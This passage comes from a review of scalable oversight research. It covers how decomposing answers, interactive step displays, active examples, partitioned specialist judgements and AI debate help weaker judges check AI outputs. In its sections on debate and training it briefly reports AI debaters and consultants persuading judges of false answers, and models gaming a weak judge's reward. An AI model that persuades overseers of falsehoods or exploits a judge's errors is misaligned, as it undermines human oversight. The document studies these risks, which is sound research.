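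Rating the answers sentence by sentence also changed which ones scored highest for correctness. When physicians rated whole answers, the doctors' answers scored 0.78 out of 1 and the AI answers scored 0.92 and 0.93. When they rated sentences, the doctors' answers rose to 0.99, while the AI answers scored 0.98 and 0.93. The doctors had written the shortest answers, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that physicians rating whole answers mistook length for correctness. If so, breaking an answer into parts can make even experts less swayed by a surface feature. The physicians may instead have marked short answers down for leaving something out, which they couldn't do when rating individual sentences.

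Specialists can also fail on single claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level researchers judge individual sentences from AI-written reports in their own fields. Some of the sentences were hidden test claims, and four fifths of those contained planted errors, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualifier. The researchers judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Huang and colleagues point out that a report can contain hundreds of claims, and that verifying one can take hours because it may mean reading several papers.

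The same specialists did much better when an AI system challenged their verdicts with evidence and they had to decide which side had the stronger case. After four rounds with increasingly capable systems, accuracy on the test claims reached 90.9%. They saw the same claims again, so some of the gain may have come from rechecking them. Specialists also decided between the arguments, and a non-expert might simply side with the AI.

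None of these studies tested whether non-experts catch more false claims in a list of an answer's parts than in the whole answer. The online workers in Jain and colleagues' study judged single sentences but were not given the complete answers for comparison.

### Splitting a solution into steps

The steps of a calculation or a program depend on each other, so a reader has to follow how one leads to the next. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether interactive displays make this easier. They gave 125 people AI solutions to school maths problems, most with a planted error, and asked them to find the faulty step. People who read ordinary text detected 73.5% of errors, while those with interactive displays detected 80.6% to 85.6% and were slightly faster.

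The ordinary text already went step by step, so the improvement came from how the steps were presented. The displays also added colours and a summary of the problem, and the study can't separate the effects of these additions from the effect of presenting the steps differently. Most adults can do school maths, so the displays helped people notice errors they could already understand rather than giving them knowledge they lacked.

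In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used harder problems and let an AI model choose the steps. They recruited 30 programmers. The 11 experts could solve the hardest problems on a popular practice site, and six had won medals at national or international olympiads. The 19 non-experts could solve medium problems but rarely hard ones.

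The researchers first had people repair faulty programs that AI models had split up in different ways. They recorded the share of tests that a program passed at each moment and added this up over the session:

assistive value = ∫₀ᵀ (share of tests passed at time t) dt

A split gets a high value if people fix the program quickly and completely. Participants also explained what had helped or hindered them. From a few of these examples, GPT-4 learned to criticise a proposed split, improve it and pick the best of several versions. Each version divided the program into short functions and described what each one was for. The researchers also checked that each version gave the same outputs as the original program on the test cases, so that the split wouldn't repair the program by accident.

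The final test used 30 programs by GPT-4 that contained errors.

| Programs fully repaired | Original program | Split by the trained system |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

Non-experts who worked with split programs did about as well as experts who worked with unsplit ones. Splitting cut the time non-experts needed to get their programs to pass an average of 68% of the tests from 40 minutes to 12. It helped very little on problems that non-experts could already fix within 25 minutes.

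In a program for a game involving piles, the system put the special cases of zero piles and equal piles in separate functions. Seeing the two side by side, people quickly realised that a third special case was missing. In a program for a puzzle with doors, the step names showed that the program treated each door separately, although the doors affected one another. A good split can therefore expose a gap or a mistaken plan, as well as make each piece simpler.

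These non-experts were still competent programmers, and would be experts by the standards of most chatbot users. They had to debug programs that did not work, which is easier than deciding whether a program that seems to work has a hidden flaw. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the subtle errors people tend to overlook. In their later experiment on training with human feedback, the errors evaluators missed were of this kind.

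### Judging what a program does

People who can't read code can still judge its output. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, used such judgments to find the right program for a question about a database.

One request was for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A plausible but wrong program lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returns every name that appears on both lists. Even a programmer could miss the mistake. The researchers' software builds a tiny database in which Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat. The wrong program returns "Alice" and the correct one returns no names. Anyone who reads the table can see that no student called Alice has both pets.

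The procedure starts with Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, producing up to 16 different candidate programs and an initial probability for each. The software then searches for a small database on which the likeliest candidates disagree, and a person chooses the correct output. Because people make mistakes, the software doesn't discard the losing programs but lowers their probabilities using Bayes' theorem:

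new probability of a program ∝ old probability × chance of this choice if the program is correct

Suppose the software starts by giving the wrong program a 60% probability and the correct one 40%. The person can choose either program's output or "none of the above". The researchers initially assumed that people know the answer 70% of the time and otherwise pick at random, which gives an 80% chance of choosing the correct output and a 10% chance of choosing each of the other options. If the person chooses the correct program's output over "Alice", that program's probability rises to 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1), or about 84%. The software can then ask another question, up to three in total.

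Eleven university students with no experience of the database language worked through 240 requests. They chose the right output 72% of the time, and their combined answers identified the right program for 75% of requests. Codex's first choice was right for 59%. The database experts who had written programs for these requests without Codex's help also scored 75%. The experts did better on easy requests (93% against 83%), but the students did better on hard ones (73% against 63%). The two groups were about equal on the very hardest requests.

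The comparison may favour the students slightly. Zhong and colleagues created the answer key by working through the requests with their own tool, and corrected 61 of the experts' 240 programs in the process. But many of the corrections are hard to dispute. For example, an expert's program for finding the youngest person returned only one name even if two people were tied for youngest.

This is the clearest case in which decomposition replaces a check that needs expertise with one that doesn't. It works only if the correct program is among the candidates, which was true for 88% of the requests. It also checks only what the program returns, so a slow program could pass. The person checking has to recognise the right output, which a student can do for a table with eight rows but a patient can't do for a drug dose. The method also can't check answers that can't be run on a small example, such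 as an explanation of V-engines.

### When each specialist can only rule something out

Some questions cross so many fields that no single expert can answer them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes dividing the judgement among specialists. Suppose a case has four possible diagnoses, each from a different branch of medicine. A cardiologist may not know what the patient has but still be confident that it isn't heart disease.

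For each question, the organiser picks one specialist at random and asks whether the option from their field is correct. If the specialist says no, the organiser knows that option is wrong. With enough of these wrong options, the organiser can estimate a model's accuracy without knowing the right answers.

Call the number of options K and the model's accuracy A. When the model is right, it never picks the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options. The ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of these, so the two coincide with probability 1/(K − 1). The rate q at which the model picks a ruled-out option is therefore:

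q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

Rearranging gives the estimator:

A = 1 − (K − 1)q

With four options and a model that picks the ruled-out one 10% of the time, accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%.

A ruled-out option gives less information than a correct answer, so the estimate is noisier. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of n correct answers takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) ruled-out options, where K is the number of options per question and A is the model's accuracy. In the example, matching 100 correct answers takes about 386 ruled-out options. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, it would take 7,100. They therefore also give formulas for combining many ruled-out options with a few correct answers.

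The estimator depends on drawing the ruled-out option evenly from the wrong ones. If specialists can decline difficult cases, they may rule out mainly the absurd options, which the model also avoids. If q drops to 5% for that reason, the formula gives 85% for a model that is really 70% accurate. Specialists must also be right when they say no. If they wrongly rule out the correct answer 5% of the time when asked about it, a 70% model will appear to score about 67%. (The two examples are new calculations.)

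The method also needs a fixed list of options with exactly one correct answer, and a separate specialist for each option. Heart damage caused by kidney disease, for example, belongs to two fields, and both specialists might reasonably claim or reject it. For open-ended problems, Yin and colleagues suggest asking each expert what they can rule out. Engineers, for instance, could each confirm that a fault doesn't come from their part of a product.

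No specialists took part in the experiments. The researchers generated the ruled-out options from answer keys, so the results support the mathematics but don't show how reliably a cardiologist can rule out heart disease in a case that no one can diagnose. Even if the method works, it estimates accuracy over many questions, so a user with one answer learns something definite only if a specialist rules that answer out.

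### What gets lost between the parts

An evaluator who only marks the parts of an answer has nowhere to record something the answer leaves out. This may be why, with either method, the physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study agreed so poorly about missing risk warnings. Splitting the program about piles did help people notice a gap, but its parts formed an obvious set with one member missing.

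The research organisation Ought (2020) tested what happens when no judge sees the whole argument. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote true and false claims about them. They supported each claim with smaller claims and quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review then each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid, and the claim passed only if every step did.

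The method classified 69% of 49 claims correctly, using settings chosen afterwards to suit the data. Three other settings scored between 55% and 67%, and rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Ought examined nine false claims that the method had accepted, and in eight of them judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting points said that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading, but the reviewer was actually excited by the film's artistic treatment of history.

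An answer can also be false because its parts are in the wrong order, even if each part is true. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, rearranged the events in story summaries. In one story, a man is violent, his girlfriend leaves him, and she later goes out with someone else. If the summary says she went out with someone else before the violence, that looks like the cause, although each event did happen. An AI evaluator that checked one fact at a time scored 50.45 at telling true summaries from rearranged ones, where 50 is chance. The same model scored 64.23 when it read the whole text. People might do better than the model did with either method, but they would have the same difficulty if they saw only separate facts.

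*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes AI-written paragraphs that mix up different people or things with the same name. A biography could combine the birthplace of one John Smith with the career of another. Someone who looks up each sentence separately will find a page that confirms it, and only a reader who considers the whole biography will notice that no such person exists.

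### Choosing the parts and checking them

Someone has to decide where to split an answer, and people are poor at predicting what will help. Wen and colleagues asked people which of two versions of a program would be easier to repair, and the people chose correctly 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-4 chose correctly 78.1% of the time after seeing examples of real repairs.

An AI model that splits an answer into parts can introduce errors. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors checked a model's division of medical conclusions into single facts and found 96.4% of the facts faithful to the original. In one of the exceptions, the original conclusion was that melatonin had reduced the side effects of chemotherapy in "some studies", but the model left out those two words. An evaluator who saw only the extracted facts would judge a stronger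 claim than the one in the original.

The parts also differ in importance. Krishna and colleagues gave every clause equal weight, so a medical answer with 19 correct clauses and one that recommends a fatal dose would score 95%. Deciding which clause is most important often takes expertise that the evaluator lacks.

Checking every part of an answer takes longer. Physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study spent 460 seconds on an answer when they rated every sentence and 239 when they rated it as a whole. Rating only three sentences brought the time back down and gave similar scores. Krishna and colleagues likewise found that checking half the clauses ranked summaries in much the same order as checking all of them.

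Checking a sample of claims works for comparing models over many answers, but it is risky for someone who needs to rely on a single answer. If an answer contains one false claim, checking a random half of its claims will miss it half the time. Krishna and colleagues were less worried about this because the AI summaries they studied contained many errors. As models make fewer mistakes, evaluators will have to check more correct claims to find each false one.

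## Does a debate between two AIs help?

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks one. Each system has an incentive to find false claims in the other's answer, whereas an evaluator who checks an answer claim by claim has to find them alone.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between two AIs in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It rests on the claim that a false statement is easier to expose than to defend. A debater who lies has to keep every later statement consistent with the lie, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If the claim is right, an AI system that learns to win debates will learn to tell the truth.

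Suppose one debater says that V-engines suit cars with plenty of room for the engine. The other replies that six cylinders in a row make a longer engine than two rows of three. A casual reader might never think of this objection but can easily follow it. The first debater could then point out that a V-engine is wider than an inline engine, and the reader would have to decide whether length or width matters more.

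### How a debate runs

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran debates about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters, who in most of the debates were people, had the whole story in front of them. A debate went as follows:

1. The judge reads a question with two possible answers and says how likely each is to be right.
2. Each debater defends one answer in an opening statement, without seeing the other's.
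3. The judge comments or asks questions, and the debaters reply. Each reply can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. Software highlights the genuine quotations.
4. The judge updates the probabilities and either ends the debate or pays a small penalty for another round.

The researchers scored judges with this formula:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and then gives the right answer 80% scores −0.42. A judge who gives each answer 50% without continuing scores −1, and one who gives the wrong answer 99% scores below −6. Judges therefore do best by reporting how confident they really are. Each debater's score was log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to that debater's answer.

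Researchers test whether having an opponent matters by comparing debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert, the consultant. The consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. Michael and colleagues gave consultants twice as much space per turn, so a round could contain as much text as a debate round. They describe consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, because the consultant is trying to convince someone who can't tell a true answer from one that only sounds true.

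### Debates about a hidden story

The first experiments with people, by Alicia Parrish and colleagues in 2022, used debates of one or two turns. These debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026).

Later experiments had better results. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, and also tried GPT-4 as a debater. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo as the debater and both people and AI models as judges.

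| Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | AI models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Debate with GPT-4 did no better than consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer, partly because GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, and 74% when it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

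Khan and colleagues tested what happens as AI debaters become more persuasive. They had each debater write several versions of an argument and used another model to pick the most convincing. AI judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters, but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. This is good support for the claim behind debate, at least for these stories, because skill at persuasion helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer.

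Arguing for the truth gives an AI less of an advantage when no other AI argues back. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a single assistant was more persuasive arguing for the truth than for a false claim only when people were very confident of their own answer. When they were unsure, false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones.

Debate also worked well here because the debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues had AI judges read debates with arguments only, with quotations only, and with both. Judges were most accurate with quotations only and least accurate with arguments only, so the debaters' arguments mainly helped the wrong side. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a plot in which the wrong answer is right.

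Michael and colleagues' debaters revealed only 3.5% of a story on average, so much of their work was finding the sentences that settled the question. The selected quotations in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study helped online workers in a similar way. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage, which suggests that some of the advantage comes from retrieving evidence rather than from the argument.

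### Technical facts with nothing to quote

Most questions people ask a chatbot don't come with a text that both sides accept. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without such a text. They collected 507 judgements from non-experts in five experiments on ten technical topics, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each writing three turns of up to 100 words.

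One question was about 1970s US policy on supersonic passenger flights. The true statement was that the United States banned them, constraining an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. One debater pointed to Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976, and the other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

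Participants first gave their general belief about the topic, such as whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers balanced these beliefs so that roughly half the participants started with the wrong one. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. They could not look anything up, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

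| Procedure | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, same question afterwards | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

After the debates in the first row, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and only four switched the other way. Consultancy changed more minds but didn't improve accuracy overall, since 16 people switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Yet average confidence rose more after consultancy, from 57 to 73 out of 100, than after debate, from 58 to 68.

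An accuracy of 57.6% is still low, and a new calculation gives it a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 68%, so these judges may have ended up no better than guessing. They had started below 50% because people with a wrong general belief usually picked the false statement that matched it. Those people improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, and people with the right general belief improved from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was statistically significant by itself.

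The comparison with consultancy is also less clear than the table suggests. Balancing was only approximate, and 60% of the consultancy group held the right general belief, against 51% of the debate group. The consultancy group therefore started higher and had less room to improve. Judging by final answers alone, debate was about 9 points ahead, which chance could easily produce. Comparing the changes instead gives debate a 19-point advantage, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 36. (These are new calculations from the published counts.)

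The second row of the table covers people who read a debate on one question and then answered another on the same topic. After reading about the US ban, for example, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because both debate groups ended with nearly the same accuracy. But that comparison is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so the benefit might carry over completely or not at all.

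The task was also simpler than much of what people ask AI systems to do. It involved isolated facts, and no subject specialists checked the statements. The AI defending the false statement had to deny well-documented achievements, such as working supersonic aircraft, which may be harder than defending a subtle mistake.

### Several judges instead of one

A developer could show the same debate to several people and count their votes. If three judges are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability:

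P = 3p² − 2p³

Voting helps only if the individual judges are better than chance. Judges who are right 60% of the time reach 65% by voting, but judges who are right 40% of the time fall to 35%.

Carro and colleagues took 216 people from three of their experiments and sorted them afterwards into groups of three who had read the same debate, rather than recruiting people to vote together. Weighted voting, in which more confident judges counted for more, had the highest accuracy in the study at 65.3%, but this is close to what the formula predicts for judges who are right 60% of the time.

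With weighted voting, the share of groups that answered correctly rose from 72.2% to 86.1% when most members held the right general belief, and from 19.4% to 44.4% when most held the wrong one. In the second case, most groups still got the answer wrong. On a new question, a developer would not know which kind of group it had.

In another experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% afterwards, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

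Judges' confidence was more useful for deciding which judgements to keep. In a pooled sample, judges were right 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. A developer could discard the less confident judgements, but would then have no verdict on many of the harder questions.

### Claims about COVID-19

People often have firm opinions about the subject they are judging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims about the disease, half the time after a debate and half after a consultancy, with 448 sessions of each. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant and could cite reference sources. Judges could ask questions over three rounds.

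| Judges | Debate: correct before and after | Consultancy: correct before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of all debates and 22.9% of all consultancies. When they began with the right answer, they abandoned it in about 13% of debates and 36% of consultancies.

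Sceptical judges improved with both procedures. They ended 4.7 points higher with debate than with the other procedure, but the difference was not significant. A direct test of whether debate's advantage depends on the judge's views was inconclusive (p = .13), so the study does not establish that the advantage is larger for mainstream judges than for sceptics. The sceptics also started out almost as accurate as everyone else, so the experiment provides little evidence about people whose opinions make them much less accurate.

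Consultancy does poorly partly because the consultant is wrong half the time, which is much worse than a good chatbot. When the consultant argued for the truth, judges ended up right in 84% of sessions, and when it argued for a falsehood, in 37%. If people responded in the same way to a consultant who was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 79% of the time, which is better than the 70% they achieved with debate. The two procedures would break even with a consultant who was right about 70% of the time. (These are new calculations from the published results.)

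A user with a reliable chatbot might therefore do better to listen to it than to stage a debate. Debate is more useful when nobody knows how reliable the AI is, or when training might have made it more convincing without making it more accurate, as happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

### How far AI judges can stand in for people

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers use weaker AI models in their place. The two can have similar average accuracy but make different mistakes. In Rahman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o judged 69.8% of claims correctly after a debate, almost the same as people, but it agreed with the human judges only 67.9% of the time. Two judges with those accuracies would agree 58% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated, so GPT-4o shared slightly less than half of the people's mistakes. The 58% and the share of mistakes in common are new calculations.

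Khan and colleagues found that AI judges have weaknesses of their own. The judges preferred longer arguments, and their verdicts could change when the two answers swapped places. They sometimes believed quotations that the software had not verified, although they were instructed not to. They were also overconfident, while people who judged the same debates tended to be underconfident.

An AI judge may also be able to answer correctly without a debate. Before reading anything, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the right statement on 85.3% of Carro and colleagues' questions, which left little room for a debate to improve its accuracy. After the debate it was right on 79.0%, a drop that chance could explain. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%.

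To imitate people with a wrong belief, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold one. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debates, whereas people with a wrong belief had become more accurate. An AI model told to play a role may keep playing it despite the debate, so this is weak evidence about how an AI judge with a real misconception would behave. But it does show that researchers can't assume an AI judge assigned a person's opinion will react as that person would.

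### Using debate to train AI models

Developers could use a judge's verdicts as training labels, rewarding a model for answers that the judge accepts. Elasky and colleagues tested how accurate such labels are on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, using AI judges that could see the whole problem. In their version of debate, one AI proposes an answer and a critic says whether it agrees and why, so neither AI has to defend a position it would not choose. In the matching form of consultancy, the proposer defends its own answer with no critic.

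They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything scores badly, even if most answers are right. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models they tried and made no difference for the other two.

In the three pairs where debate helped, it did so mainly by reducing how often judges accepted wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones in those pairs, but no better in the other two, so the judge had little to learn from it there. Debate may help only when the critic has this advantage, but five pairs are too few to establish this, particularly because the successful pairs also contained the most capable models.

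A single critique brought almost all of the benefit. Further argument between the AIs rarely changed the judge's verdict. On programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not produce the same gain, so extra text alone doesn't explain the result. For labelling answers, the shortest useful form of debate is therefore close to what McAleese and colleagues did with CriticGPT.

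Kenton and colleagues also trained a model on the judge's verdicts. One copy of a Gemini model solved maths problems, another copy criticised the solutions, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether the final answer was right. For example, if six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 points and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

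Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while the solver's real accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked about 2 points higher (74.7% against 72.6%) and stayed close to its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed a little under half of the gap between training without one and training on correct answers. Staying near the peak probably matters more than the 2 points, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

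Debaters can learn to exploit a judge's errors, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. This also left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

When the researchers made the judge even weaker, it did better if the solver also replied to the critic. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but they were labelling answers with fixed models, and a reply may matter more during training or for a judge who can barely follow the problem. Both studies used tasks with definite answers, so it is much less clear how well a judge would do with a debate about whether a business plan is sensible.

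### Checking the answer or picking a winner

A judge can reach the right verdict without checking anything, by siding with the debater who seems more trustworthy. Many participants in Si and colleagues' study did something similar when they saw explanations for both sides and chose the more convincing one. Carro and colleagues recorded people's answers and confidence, which can't show how they decided. Their test with related questions gives better evidence, because someone who understood that Concorde carried paying passengers could work out the answer about the accident in 2000, but merely liking one debater's manner wouldn't help. However, the gain on those questions was too uncertain to show how people had decided.

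Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy in which the judge chose the wrong answer, and noted why. A single mistake could have several causes.

| Cause of the mistake | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The honest side did not use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument for the right answer | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
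| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge relied on superficial behaviour | 13% | 8% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from the consultant | Does not apply | 52% |

Debaters' style played a part in at most about a fifth of the debates that judges got wrong, and missing or overlooked evidence was a much more common cause. Khan and colleagues found something similar when they read human judges' explanations of their wrong verdicts. In the debates they misjudged, the AI with the right answer had usually argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations. This suggests that judges pay attention to evidence when a debater presents it.

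Michael and colleagues had only about 25 mistakes of each kind to examine, though, and they assigned the causes themselves. A judge swayed by a confident tone may not have known it or written it down. Both analyses also leave out the correct verdicts, and judges may have reached some of those for bad reasons.

Human consultants quoted more of the story per round than human debaters did, but judges were less accurate with consultants. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges in a debate also believe statements that the opponent fails to refute. This shortcut is reasonable, but it relies on the debaters instead of checking the content. It fails when the opponent also misses the error, which could easily happen if both debaters are copies of the same model.

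Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the tactics used in debates and consultancies about COVID-19. Both models found conflicting evidence, which judges could check, in about 67% of debates, compared with 43–56% of consultancies. Appeals to emotion were rare. The judges also had to justify their final answers in writing. However, we can't tell from a count of tactics which ones changed anyone's mind.

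The most direct evidence comes from AI judges. Elasky and colleagues reviewed the judges' written reasoning to see whether they worked through the problem themselves before reaching a correct verdict. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judges worked through the problem in at least 91% of the reviewed cases with a critic. In the other two pairs, they did so in 61–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–53% with one. Those judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

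A critic can therefore make a judge check less. That would be harmful with the critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, which often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. If a critic objects to nearly every answer, the judge learns almost nothing from the fact that it objected and can only benefit by checking the objection.
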